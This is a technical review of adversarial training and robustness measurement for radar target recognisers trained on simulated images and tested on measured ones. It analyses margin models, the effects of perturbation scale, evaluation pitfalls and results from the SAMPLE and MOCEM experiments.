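Here acc₁ is the accuracy of classifier f on the standard images, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed ones, and β is a baseline that predicts acc₂ from acc₁. The baseline is fitted to existing classifiers trained without any robustness method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier with positive ρ does better on the changed images than its standard accuracy predicts. In most of the paper's tests, acc₂ is clean accuracy on new photographs, so "robustness" here need not involve an attacker.

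In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by following the original procedure. Across their networks, clean accuracy on the new images was about 1.69 times the original accuracy minus 72.7 points. One network scored 95.9% on the original images and 89.7% on the new ones, a loss of 6.2 points. The trend predicts 89.4%, so its effective robustness was only 0.3 points, and it lost about as much as expected for a network with its original accuracy. Because the slope is greater than 1, the trend predicts smaller losses for more accurate networks. The best network on their list fell by 2.9 points and the worst by 12.5.

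A method can also have high effective robustness and still be useless, if it lowers accuracy on both the original and the changed images but lowers it more on the original ones. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is accuracy on the changed images with the method minus accuracy without it. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarially trained versions of one common network scored 8.5 points lower on average than the ordinary version.

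Li and colleagues apply the same formula to robust accuracy, so the baseline predicts robust accuracy on changed images from robust accuracy on the original ones. A radar version would need a few dozen recognisers, all trained on one set of simulated images and attacked on both simulated and measured images. A method whose robustness carries over to measured images unusually well would lie above the baseline. Such a baseline would apply to only one simulator. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls the original definition "single-ID" because it relies on a single in-distribution test set, one that resembles the training images. A recogniser trained on MOCEM images and another trained on SAMPLE's simulated images share no such test set.

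Effective robustness compares a recogniser with similar recognisers. To compare the fall in robust accuracy with the fall in clean accuracy, we also need to know roughly how far each would normally fall.

### A model with one margin

An image's margin is the score the recogniser gives the correct class minus the highest score it gives any other class. The recogniser is right when the margin is above zero. If the margins of simulated test images follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1 ("unit noise"), the clean accuracy on simulated images is Φ(m), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

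An attacker can lower every margin by a limited amount. For a two-class linear recogniser, the limit is the budget times the length of the weight vector under an L2 budget, and the budget times the sum of the absolute weights under an L∞ budget. Let ε be this limit in units of the noise. An image is still classified correctly under attack if its margin is above ε, so robust accuracy is Φ(m−ε). Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove a stronger result for two classes whose images follow bell curves. Under an L2 budget, the lowest error that any classifier, including a deep network, can achieve under attack equals the lowest possible ordinary error after each class average has moved towards the other by ε.

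Assume finally that going from simulated to measured images lowers the average margin by d. Recht and colleagues use a similar idea to explain their trends. They give each classifier a skill and each image a difficulty, make the chance of a correct answer Φ(skill − difficulty), and treat the new test set as slightly more difficult. The four numbers become:

| | Simulated images | Measured images |
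|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Φ(m) | Φ(m−d) |
| Robust accuracy | Φ(m−ε) | Φ(m−ε−d) |

Here are two recognisers, one with wide margins and a moderate attacker, the other with narrow margins and a strong attacker:

| | m = 2.5, ε = 1.5, d = 0.7 | m = 1.2, ε = 2.2, d = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.4% to 96.4% | 88.5% to 57.9% |
| Robust accuracy | 84.1% to 61.8% | 15.9% to 2.3% |
| Points lost, clean and robust | 3.0 and 22.3 | 30.6 and 13.6 |
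| Share lost, clean and robust | 3% and 27% | 35% and 86% |

In the left column, the gap barely affects clean accuracy but removes more than a quarter of robust accuracy. Most images had margins far above zero, so losing 0.7 changed few answers. The attack had already removed most of that margin, so the same loss pushed many images over the boundary. In the right column, robust accuracy falls by less than half as many points as clean accuracy, but it starts at only 15.9 and ends near zero.

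The points lost are the area under the bell curve over an interval of width d, which ends at m for clean accuracy and at m−ε for robust accuracy. The curve is highest at zero, so the interval whose midpoint is closer to zero covers more area. Robust accuracy therefore loses more points exactly when m is greater than (ε+d)/2. That threshold is 1.1 for the left column, where m is 2.5, and 1.6 for the right column, where m is 1.2, so robust accuracy loses more in the left column and clean accuracy loses more in the right.

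Robust accuracy loses a larger share than clean accuracy for every positive ε and d, because the ratio Φ(x−d)/Φ(x) gets smaller as x falls. We should therefore expect this result from the simplest possible gap, and it doesn't show that adversarial training learned something false about the vehicles.

A better comparison applies the inverse of Φ, called the probit transformation, to each accuracy, which recovers the average margin. Under the model, clean and robust accuracy should both fall by exactly d on this scale. In the example at the start of this section, clean accuracy falls from 1.64 to 0.84, so d = 0.80. The same drop would take robust accuracy from 60% to 29%, but it only fell to 48%. By this standard, the recogniser's robustness held up better than the model predicts, even though robust accuracy fell by a larger share than clean accuracy. For the photograph network from Li and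 colleagues, the same calculation predicts a robust accuracy of 23% on the changed images, close to the 25% they measured.

### What the margin model leaves out

In the model, the gap only shifts the margins. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) analyses a more general case, where the change of data multiplies the difference between two classes by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and also pushes the images in a random direction. This push hardly affects a linear classifier when images have many pixels, because its direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the weights. Clean accuracy in this setting is Φ(αm/γ), and adding an attacker gives a robust accuracy of Φ((αm−ε)/γ). These formulas fit the example at the start if measured images have about 20% less difference between classes and 56% more noise than simulated ones.

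Extra noise can even raise robust accuracy. For the recogniser with narrow margins, increasing the noise by a quarter without the shift lowers clean accuracy from 88.5% to 83.1% but raises robust accuracy from 15.9% to 21.2%. This happens because the noise puts a few more images far enough on the correct side of the decision boundary that the attack can't make the recogniser misclassify them. Robust accuracy could therefore rise in principle on measured images without the recogniser being better suited to them.

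Changes in the pattern of the noise are harder to handle. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that a straight trend explained 93% of the variation in clean accuracy between networks on noisy CIFAR-10 photographs when the added noise varied across pixels in the same way as the photographs themselves, but only 44% when the noise was independent in every pixel. Real ground differs from simulated ground in texture as well as brightness, so radar trends could be loose too. Even a good fit would not confirm the bell-curve model. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) shows that trends can also look straight on the probit scale under more general conditions.

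The model's most important simplification for this topic is that it keeps ε fixed. In a network, ε depends on how steeply the scores change as the pixels change, and adversarial training reduces that steepness only around the training images. If the recogniser with wide margins responds 50% more steeply to changes in measured images than in simulated ones, its ε rises from 1.5 to 2.25. Its clean accuracy on measured images is still 96.4%, but its robust accuracy is 33% rather than 61.8%. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this drop, so a good clean result on measured images can't replace an attack on them.

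The model also has no classes. Dobriban and colleagues analyse three classes arranged along a line, with the outer two slightly more common than the middle one. They show that a classifier that never predicts the middle class can make fewer errors under attack than the classifier that makes the fewest errors on clean data. A recogniser trained against attacks might likewise stop predicting a vehicle whose images resemble those of several others. An average over ten vehicles could hide this, so robust accuracy is worth computing for each class.

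### Would adversarial training learn the vehicle or the simulator?

The value of d also depends on how the recogniser was trained. There are reasonable arguments both that adversarial training decreases d and that it increases d.

Adversarial training may help a recogniser transfer from simulated to measured images by discouraging it from using faint cues. Dobriban and colleagues find that, for two normally distributed classes and an L∞ attack budget of ε, the best linear classifier ignores every pixel whose average differs between the classes by less than 2ε, since the attacker can cancel that difference. Many of a simulator's quirks are probably faint, such as a slightly wrong noise texture or a small difference in the tone of the ground. An adversarially trained recogniser should therefore rely more on the strong echoes of the hull and turret, which simulated and measured images are more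 likely to share. This would fit the clean accuracies in Camus and colleagues' 2022 study, where adversarial training was the only approach with acceptable results on measured images outside the ideal conditions of SAMPLE.

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) contains a second argument in favour. If the change of data shifts each class's average image by at most ε, clean error after the change cannot exceed worst-case error before it, because the attacker could have chosen the same shift. Robust accuracy on simulated images would then be a lower bound on clean accuracy on measured ones. By the same argument, a recogniser that withstands a budget of 16 grey levels on simulated images should withstand 8 on measured images, provided the gap between the two takes up no more than the other 8.

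Some differences between simulated and measured images are too large for any perturbation budget small enough to train with. A missing bright point can change a pixel by 100 grey levels or more, and moving a vehicle three pixels to the left changes almost every pixel near its edges. More generally, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) argues that resistance to adversarial perturbations can indicate resistance to some common kinds of image damage, but not when the measure that limits the attacker doesn't match the way real images change.

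The same preference for strong cues could also make adversarial training worse than ordinary training, because some simulator errors are strong cues. For example, the spoilers of Camus and colleagues' BTR60 produce false bright echoes that are the same in every simulated BTR60 and too large for the attacker to erase. Adversarial training could make a recogniser rely on these echoes more than ordinary training would, and its margin on measured images would then shrink more.

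Robustness is more likely to fall more than clean accuracy when the training set is small. Ding and colleagues trained networks against PGD on sets of handwritten digits and photographs, ranging from 1,000 images to the full training sets. With few images, the networks became robust on the training images but much less so on new ones, and the difference shrank as the training set grew. SAMPLE's usual training split has 806 simulated images, fewer than the smallest set in that study. A simulator can supply far more views, but views of a single 3D model all contain the same errors in the vehicle's shape.

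Results from photographs don't settle this question. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) found that robustness learned on several kinds of image carried over to an unseen kind, while Recht and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network on their rebuilt CIFAR-10 images and found that its clean accuracy lay almost exactly on the trend for ordinary networks.

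I expect the answer to depend on which simulator errors are strong relative to the perturbation budget. One test would be to train an ordinary and an adversarially trained recogniser on the same simulated images, then compare how far the clean accuracy of each falls on measured data, on the probit scale (d). If adversarial training teaches features that simulated and measured images share, the adversarially trained recogniser should have the smaller d. If that recogniser fits the simulator's errors instead, its d should be larger, or its robust accuracy should fall by more than d. Maps of the pixels that most influence each recogniser could hint at the cause, but they wouldn't measure robustness.

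### What ε means after a change of scale

Robust accuracy on two kinds of image is comparable only if the attacker has the same power over both, which equal values of ε don't guarantee. Suppose measured images have 70% of the contrast of simulated ones, so that both the noise and the differences between vehicles are 70% as large. A simple linear recogniser gives the same clean answers, because multiplying every score by 0.7 doesn't change which is highest. But the attacker may still change each pixel by the full ε, which is now 1.43 times as large relative to the margins. For the recogniser with wide margins, robust accuracy falls from 84% to 64% while clean accuracy stays at 99.4%. This fall is nearly as large as the one from the simulation gap in the earlier table, although only the contrast has changed.

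The opposite can also happen. If one bright point in a simulated image is too strong, scaling can leave the image with too little contrast. The same ε is then weaker on the measured image than on the simulated one, so robustness appears to transfer to measured data better than it does.

Ding and colleagues give an extreme example of how the effect of a given ε depends on the way an image carries information. Every pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1, and a perfect classifier makes no errors on unperturbed images in either of two versions of the task. In the first version, the class depends on whether one particular pixel is above one half. An attacker succeeds only if that pixel is within ε of one half, which happens for a share 2ε of the images. In the second, the class depends on whether the sum of all the pixels is above half its maximum. The sums of random images all lie close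 to the middle, and moving every pixel by ε shifts the sum by a large amount, so the attacker nearly always succeeds. With 128 by 128 pixels and ε = 8/255, the attacker succeeds on about 6% of images in the first version and at least 98% in the second.

They found the same sensitivity in real images. They varied the saturation of CIFAR-10 photographs, where higher saturation pushes pixel values towards 0 or 1, and trained new networks against PGD at each level. From the original photographs to fairly strongly saturated ones, clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%, but robust accuracy at the same ε rose from 43.2% to 79.7%. With less saturation than the original, robust accuracy was 33.0%. Raising every pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4, which changes the brightness curve, left ordinary networks' clean accuracy almost unchanged, while the robust accuracy of adversarially trained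 networks varied widely. Radar researchers often apply a fourth root, which is a more drastic change of the same type (a power of 0.25).

These results show that the pixel scale alone can change robust accuracy by tens of points, but not what happens when a recogniser trained on one version is used on another, because the network was retrained for each version. There is also no simple formula to correct for the effect of scale. To test whether the distance between classes explained the differences, Ding and colleagues rescaled the original handwritten digits and a pure black-and-white version until the distances matched those of a smoothed version. Robust accuracy still differed, at 91.3% on the smoothed digits, 94.6% on the original ones and 98.6% on the black-and-white ones.

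For radar, a sensible precaution is to use the same fixed conversion from echo strength to pixel value for simulated and measured images. If the conversion is logarithmic, the attack budget can be stated in decibels, and a budget of 1 decibel lets the attacker raise the power of any echo by about 26% in either kind of image. This still doesn't describe a physical attack very well, because a metal reflector on the ground adds a given amount of echo power, which is a huge increase relative to a shadow but a tiny one relative to a bright hull.

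Reporting robust accuracy at many budgets instead of one also helps show why it fell. If stretching the ε axis makes the measured and simulated curves match, a difference in scale may explain the whole fall. If no stretch makes them match, something else has changed.

### What a sound test needs

The attacks should be white-box, computed on the measured images with the weights of the recogniser under test. A perturbation computed on a simulated image and then added to its measured partner is weaker, because the most harmful direction differs between the two images. Peng and colleagues attacked networks trained on measured images, using ε = 16/255, and had an average success rate of about 80% with measured data but about 40% with only simulated data. They argue that an attacker with only simulated data is the more realistic threat. That may be right, but a test with such an attacker measures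 the effect of the attacker's limited data as well as the recogniser's robustness.

The attack must also be strong. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of adversarially trained networks, found that several published defences had much lower robust accuracy than their papers claimed. It tests networks with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that need no manual tuning. Tuning matters because a step size that suits simulated images may be wrong for measured ones with a different contrast. The attack would then fail more often on measured images, and the recogniser would appear to keep its robustness. One check is to add more attack steps, which should make little difference to robust accuracy. Another is to raise the perturbation budget until robust accuracy reaches zero. If it never does, the attack is probably broken.

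Researchers should choose the network, training budget and stopping point without using the measured test images, because repeated use of a test set can make a model look better than it is. Recht and colleagues call this effect the adaptivity gap, and found little sign of it in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after years of heavy use. Their finding is only mildly reassuring for radar, where the measured test set may have a few hundred images and, unlike in their case, the training images come from a different source than the test images.

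Early stopping can also make robustness seem to fall more than clean accuracy. Suppose clean accuracy on measured images varies between training rounds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and an engineer keeps the network from the round with the highest clean accuracy out of 50. If the rounds vary independently, this choice adds about 7 points to clean accuracy by luck. It adds nothing to robust accuracy if robust accuracy varies independently of clean accuracy.

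The comparison should change only one thing at a time. SAMPLE's usual split changes the elevation as well as switching from simulated to measured images, so the simulated baseline should use simulated images at 17°, the same elevation as the measured test images. Computing relative robustness also requires running the same tests on an ordinary recogniser with the same design, trained on the same simulated images.

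Testing at one size of gap between training and test data isn't enough either. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) finds that a model's advantage under one degree of change may vanish when the change is only slightly stronger. A simulator can provide intermediate steps. For example, a model could be tested on simulated images with a different ground, then with a different version of the vehicle, and finally on measured images.

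The safest images for tuning come from a second simulator or from vehicle models not used in training. An engineer who tunes on SAMPLE's 806 measured images at 14° to 16° has used measured data, even if the training set contains none, and should report the result that way.

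## Does adversarial training on simulated radar images improve recognition of measured ones?

Several groups have trained radar recognisers adversarially on simulated images alone, then tested them on unattacked measured images. The clean accuracies they report show whether adversarial training helps a recogniser cope with the gap between simulated and measured images, but not how well it would perform under attack.

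Adversarial training on simulated radar images might improve recognition of measured ones by stopping the network from relying on the simulator's many faint errors. This benefit isn't obvious, since on photographs adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on images like those in the training set.

Lewis, Cai and Bullard found that adversarial training on simulated images only marginally improved recognition of measured ones. Their paper, *Adversarial training on SAR images* (2020), is one of the few works on the subject that Majumder (2024) lists in *Adversarial ML Radar Literature*. They computed adversarial examples from simulated images and trained a recogniser on these and the original images together, whereas the objective of Mądry and colleagues contains only attacked images. They hoped that the extra examples would push the boundaries between classes outwards, so that more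 measured images would land on the correct side.

### The SAMPLE experiments

Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, tested the idea much more thoroughly. They used SAMPLE's usual split, with 806 simulated images for training and 539 measured ones for testing, and three networks: one from an earlier paper, the common 18-layer ResNet18, and a wider ResNet18. Two training runs with identical settings can give quite different accuracies on measured images because the starting weights and image order are random, so they trained each setting 100 times and compared averages.

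Their adversarial training used PGD, with L∞ budgets of 2, 4 or 8 grey levels out of 255. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2020) had used the same range to train radar recognisers to withstand noise and errors in the phase of the radar signal.

Without any special technique, accuracy on unperturbed measured images was about 50%. Adversarial training added 21.5 percentage points on average. Gaussian noise (random changes to each pixel, drawn from a bell curve) did about as well and takes far less compute, since it needs no extra passes through the network.

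The team also tried several other techniques:

- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's internal units at each training step.
- Label smoothing asks the network for slightly less than full confidence in the correct class.
- Mixup blends pairs of training images, along with their labels.
- A cosine loss rewards the network for getting the relative sizes of its scores right and ignores their overall size.
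- Ensembling (or bagging) averages the answers of several networks trained separately.

The best setting for a single network reached 91.87%, and ensembles passed 95%.

Adversarial training was not essential to these results. For ResNet18, noise and dropout together gave an average accuracy of 88.28%. Adding adversarial training raised this to 89.50%, or about seven more of the 539 test images correct. Adding label smoothing instead raised it to 91.09%, or about 15 more images, with almost no extra computing time. Averaging over 100 runs removes most of the randomness of training, but every run used the same 539 test images, so a difference of seven images might not reappear on another measured set. The accuracy of the best setting is also slightly overstated, because that setting was the best of many on these same images.

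Inkawhich and colleagues also tested whether the recognisers could spot measured images of vehicles outside the ten training classes. The recognisers were nearly 10% more effective at this than baseline methods.

### What the saliency maps can show

To find out why their recognisers improved, Inkawhich and colleagues examined saliency maps, which show how much each pixel affects a network's answer. In the basic version, one computes the gradient of a class's score with respect to every pixel and displays its absolute value as a picture. If *z* is the score and *x*ᵢ the value of pixel *i*, the map's value at that pixel is

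$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A small change to a bright pixel in the map would move the score a lot. Ideally, the bright pixels are on the hull, the turret and the edge of the shadow. Bright pixels scattered over empty ground mean that clutter can change the answer.

Because the simulated ground in SAMPLE is uniform, a recogniser trained on it can't use the ground as a shortcut the way one trained on MSTAR can. But it also doesn't learn to ignore rocks, plants and speckle, so the unfamiliar texture in a measured image shifts every score up or down more or less at random.

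The team also compared the networks' internal features for simulated and measured images. They concluded from the two analyses that their recognisers had learned a "more cohesive representation" of both. This suggests that the techniques made the networks respond to what the two kinds of image share. It doesn't show that adversarial training was responsible, since noise and dropout raised accuracy more.

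A recogniser with a tidy saliency map can still be easy to attack, even though the map comes from the same kind of gradient that an attacker follows. Under an L∞ budget of ε, an attacker can lower the score by about ε times the sum of all the values in the map. People normally scale a map before displaying it so that its largest value appears white, which hides the sum. Two recognisers could therefore have maps that look identical, both concentrated on the vehicle, even though one has gradients ten times as large relative to its margins and is much easier to fool.

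### The same methods with less favourable data

SAMPLE's simulated vehicles closely match the measured ones in shape and position, but such a close match can't be assumed when a recogniser is deployed. So in 2022, Camus and colleagues repeated the experiments on two harder tests. They used ResNet18, the network that had done best, and averaged 50 training runs per setting.

In one test, they trained on their own MOCEM simulations and tested on measured MSTAR images from all directions. In the other, they trained on SAMPLE's simulated images and tested on their altered SAMPLE test set, which has off-centre vehicles and extra T72s and BMP2s. They ran each test twice, once with the training vehicles centred and once with each training image shifted at random by up to five pixels (about a metre) in each direction. The table gives clean accuracy on measured images. The SAMPLE column gives Inkawhich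 and colleagues' original results.

| Training method | SAMPLE | Altered SAMPLE, random shifts | MOCEM to MSTAR, centred | MOCEM to MSTAR, random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special technique | 63.8% | 38.5% | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 47.8% | 27.2% | 54.5% |
| Noise and dropout | 88.3% | 56.3% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Noise, dropout and label smoothing | 91.1% | 54.8% | 20.3% | 31.4% |
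| Noise, dropout and adversarial training | 89.5% | 66.1% | 21.9% | 36.9% |

On the MOCEM images, adversarial training scored highest of the nine techniques and combinations, both without shifts (27.2%) and with them (54.5%). But 27.2% is poor when guessing gives 10%, and 54.5% is still 22 points below the result on SAMPLE. The combination that did best on SAMPLE fell from 91.1% there to 20.3% on the MOCEM images.

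Random shifts helped more than adversarial training. They raised the plain network's accuracy by almost 20 points, from 23.5% to 43.1%, while adversarial training added 3.7 points without shifts and 11.4 with them. If every vehicle sits in the same place during training, the network can learn to rely on bright points at fixed positions.

Camus and colleagues report that every method converged well on the simulated images, including the methods that later misclassified four out of five measured images. They concluded that watching the training was not a useful way to tune the settings. An engineer without measured images could therefore not have known which method to choose.

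They considered two explanations for the low scores. The techniques might depend on simulated vehicles that match the measured ones, or the MOCEM images might be too poor to learn from. The altered SAMPLE test supports the first explanation, because accuracy fell there too even though most of the vehicle models still matched. They later ruled out the second by training a much better recogniser on the same MOCEM images.

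### A one-step attack and a randomised simulator

That recogniser combines adversarial training with domain randomisation. It trains against one-step FGSM attacks under an L2 budget instead of many-step PGD attacks under an L∞ budget. Camus and colleagues acknowledge that FGSM's better results may seem surprising, since PGD finds stronger attacks, but note that other researchers also got better results with FGSM.

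The change of norm may matter as much as the number of steps. Under an L2 budget, unlike an L∞ one, an attack can concentrate on a few pixels that the network relies on. Simulators often get a vehicle's bright points wrong, and an attack that sharply dims one of them may resemble such mistakes more closely than one that changes every pixel slightly. This could explain the better results, but testing it would require an experiment that changes only the norm.

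The domain randomisation varies the resolution from about 0.20 to 0.35 m, the radar's own noise from −25 to −15 decibels, and the clutter from −20 to −5 decibels, a roughly 30-fold range in power. It also shifts the vehicle by up to five pixels in each direction. The team made the ranges for clutter and position especially wide because nobody knows these in advance. They also delete a random half of the points on the vehicle that are brighter than half the maximum, so that the network can't depend on any particular bright point.

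The full system reached 75.34% on measured MSTAR images. To measure each part's contribution, the team removed the parts one at a time, again averaging over 50 training runs. The next table lists these results in the opposite order, starting with the plain network.

| Recogniser | Clean accuracy on measured MSTAR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, clutter fixed at −15 decibels | 23.52% | |
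| With random shifts | 43.06% | 19.5 |
| With domain randomisation | 50.48% | 7.4 |
| With adversarial training | 66.70% | 16.2 |
| DenseNet121, a larger network, replaces ResNet18 | 73.36% | 6.7 |
| With the average of ten networks | 74.24% | 0.9 |
| With the average over 20 shifted copies of each test image | 75.34% | 1.1 |

The rise from 50.5% to 66.7% is the best evidence that adversarial training helps a recogniser trained on imperfect simulations recognise measured images. The two recognisers differed only in the attack used during training, and the 16-point gain is too large to be noise.

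The order in which the two techniques are removed affects how much of the gain is credited to each. Camus and colleagues measured the effect of domain randomisation only in networks without adversarial training. There it added 7.4 points if the engineer had guessed the right clutter level, and 25 points compared with a network whose clutter was fixed at −20 decibels. They credit the two techniques together with about 45 points. In their own results, the combined gain is 41 points if the engineer guessed the clutter badly and under 24 if the guess was good.

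The team also compared the 75% with the 27% from the best earlier method, a lead of 48 points. A fairer baseline would be the 54.5% that adversarial training reached once the training images had random shifts. With the same ResNet18 and no averaging, the new approach scored 66.7%, about 12 points higher. That gain came from the randomised simulator and the new form of attack together, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

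The team tested a million ten-network averages drawn from 50 trained networks, and their accuracy ranged only from 74.43% to 76.24%. These averages share networks and were all tested on the same images, so the range doesn't show how much accuracy would change with new vehicles or a new site.

Accuracy varied much more between vehicles. It was 95.9% for the 2S1 howitzer but only 47.6% for the BRDM2 scout car. Errors in the vehicle models don't explain the pattern well. The six classes whose models had listed faults averaged 72.7%, compared with 76.8% for the other four, which include the BRDM2. The D7 bulldozer scored 81.8% even though its simulated blade was in the wrong position.

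The recogniser trained on simulated images averaged 80.2% on the BMP2 and 77.2% on the T72, compared with 67.7% and 71.6% for networks trained on measured images of one version of a vehicle and tested on the others. But those networks used a 2015 method without adversarial training or domain randomisation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training images from that of the method.

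More simulated views also helped. On the altered SAMPLE test, restricted to five classes, the new approach scored 64.1% with 386 training images and 78.8% with 2,215. The best earlier method, trained on SAMPLE's own simulated images with random shifts, scored 55.5%. The extra views came from the same five vehicle models, so a recogniser can benefit from more viewing directions even when the vehicle shapes are no more accurate.

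### Results since 2022

The same French team has published most of the follow-up work. It has used ADASCA, its combination of adversarial training and domain randomisation, to train recognisers on images from better simulators. The accuracies below are clean accuracies on measured MSTAR images.

| Year | Simulated training images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | MOCEM | 75.3% |
| 2025 | MOCEM, with finer source images | 80.6% |
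| 2025 | Salsa | 86.4% |
| 2025 | MOCEM and Salsa together | 87.9% |
| 2026 | Salsa, with nine rough ground surfaces | 87% |

The progress since 2022 has come mainly from better simulated images. In 2025, Camus and colleagues attributed MOCEM's improvement to source images with finer pixels, which place each echo more precisely before the program applies the radar's blur. Replacing MOCEM with Salsa, while keeping the same vehicle models and training method, added another 5.8 points. The combined recogniser still labelled 20.4% of T72 images as T62s. Counting both tanks as a single class raises its accuracy to 92.1%.

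Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 paper includes a run without adversarial training, so they don't show whether it still adds 16 points now that the simulated images are better. It might add less, because there are fewer errors left for it to compensate for. It can't make up for a poor simulation, though. In 2026, Camus and colleagues used adversarial training throughout while varying how densely Salsa covers the vehicle with rays. Accuracy fell from about 85% when each ray represented a square centimetre of surface to 79.5% at 100 square centimetres and 41.6% at 1,000.

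One team developed the method and tested it repeatedly on MSTAR, so it may have become fitted to that dataset. Camus and colleagues also report a single-blind study on another measured dataset, with different vehicles, a different radar and different viewing angles. The people who simulated the images and trained the recognisers never saw the test data. The team describes the results as similar, which is reassuring about the method as a whole, but gives no accuracy figures for this study.

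*Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) applies the approach to detection, the task of finding vehicles in a large scene. Its training images combine simulated vehicles with measured backgrounds, so the detectors learn from some measured data. The backgrounds are much easier to collect because they don't have to contain the vehicles of interest.

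Other groups have worked on related methods. According to the 2025 paper by Camus and colleagues, Delhommé and colleagues reached almost 71% on MSTAR with MOCEM images by altering the simulated echoes of individual parts of a vehicle during training. Clark, Walters and Zelnio (2024), in *Adversarial physics-based augmentations for robust training using synthetic data*, used an adversary of a different kind. Theirs chooses the background and the sensor settings during training, whereas domain randomisation draws them at random. One can write such an objective as

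$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(v,y)}\Big[\max_{s \in \mathcal{R}} L\big(\theta,\, I(v,s),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where *v* is a simulated vehicle of class *y*, *s* is a choice of background and sensor settings from a permitted range ℛ, and *I* is the resulting image. The maximum has the same place here as in ordinary adversarial training, but the adversary can only produce images that the simulator could have made. A recogniser trained this way should cope better with unusual ground or a noisy radar. It has no particular reason to resist an attacker who may change each pixel separately.

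In 2025, Senczyszyn and colleagues studied noise and dropout, using training sets that mixed measured and simulated images in different proportions. These methods are alternatives to adversarial training that take less computation, and the study does not address adversarial training itself.

### A regulariser, or features that carry over?

Gaussian noise matched adversarial training on SAMPLE, so it is unclear what adversarial training contributes. It may act as a regulariser, stopping the network from fitting its training images too closely. Regularisers help most when training images are few, as they are in SAMPLE. Adversarial training may also, or instead, steer the network towards features that simulated and measured images share. If it is only a regulariser, noise should be able to replace it, and its benefit should shrink as the training set grows.

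The mathematics gives a reason to expect noise and adversarial training to have similar effects. Take a network with two classes and the usual logistic loss. Let *m* be the margin, *p* the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and ∇*m* the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels. For small perturbations, an attack with an L2 budget of ε raises the loss by about

$$(1-p)\,\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla m\rVert_2$$

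while Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel raises it on average by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\sigma^2\,\lVert\nabla m\rVert_2^2$$

Both expressions grow with the length of the gradient, so training against either one makes the network less sensitive to small changes. This should also reduce the effect of small errors in the simulation.

But noise has to be much larger than an attack to have the same effect, because random changes to different pixels mostly cancel out. Noise strong enough to flatten the network may therefore hide the vehicle's weaker echoes and the edge of its shadow, which an equally effective attack can leave visible.

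The results with MOCEM images fit this account. With random shifts, adversarial training raised accuracy by 11.4 points, while noise and dropout lowered it by 13.1. The kind of error in each simulated set may also matter. SAMPLE's vehicles are accurate but its ground is too smooth, so random noise supplies some of the missing texture. MOCEM's vehicles have errors in shape, such as a missing bumper or a turret that points the wrong way, which noise does not correct.

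Results on the altered SAMPLE test with random shifts also suggest that adversarial training does something different from noise and dropout. Adversarial training alone added 9.3 points, noise and dropout added 17.7, and all three together added 27.5, close to the sum of the separate gains. On the original SAMPLE test, the separate gains were 12.9 and 24.4 points, but the combination gained only 25.7. Some of that overlap is unavoidable, since the full sum would have taken accuracy above 100%. Without random shifts, however, adding adversarial training to noise and dropout gained only 0.1 points on the altered test, so the pattern isn't consistent.

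The 16-point gain in the 2022 ablation is harder to attribute to simple regularisation, because the network without adversarial training was already trained on images with random clutter, random radar noise and randomly deleted bright points. It also had 21,600 images, far more than SAMPLE offers, and they changed in every round. But those images show only ten vehicle models, half a degree apart, so the network could still overfit to the peculiarities of those models. Adversarial training may have acted as a regulariser by reducing that overfitting.

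The noise may also have been at a disadvantage because Camus and colleagues chose the norm and type of attack that gave the best results on their own data, whereas Inkawhich and colleagues had developed their methods on SAMPLE. Camus and colleagues also always combined noise with dropout, so dropout alone could have caused the harm on MOCEM images. Weaker noise without dropout might have helped.

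Adversarial training seems to provide a benefit that random noise doesn't when the simulated vehicles are inaccurate. It is less clear whether the benefit comes from finding shared features, because both explanations predict higher clean accuracy on measured images. A simple control would be to repeat the ablation, replacing each attack with a random perturbation of the same length. If accuracy fell back to about 50%, the benefit would come from the perturbation's direction.

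Accuracy on held-out simulated images would also help show whether adversarial training makes a recogniser give up features peculiar to the simulator or only prevents memorisation. In the first case, accuracy should fall a little on simulated images and rise on measured ones, whereas in the second it should rise on both. The French team already has MOCEM and Salsa images of the same ten vehicle models, so it could also train on one simulator's images and test on the other's, with and without adversarial training. This test needs no measured images. The two simulators make different errors in the echoes, so a gain from adversarial training would show that it makes a recogniser less dependent on one simulator's errors.

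## How do radar recognisers fare when attacked across the simulation gap?

No published study appears to report how accurate recognisers trained on simulated radar images are when attacked on measured ones. Their clean accuracy on MSTAR, a dataset of measured images, now reaches almost 88%.

Three groups came close to testing this. Camus and colleagues use adversarial training in all their recent recognisers, but report attacks only on simulated images. In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues trained against PGD with budgets of up to 8 grey levels and tested on SAMPLE's 539 measured images. They could have attacked those images too, but their results appear to cover only clean accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar vehicles.

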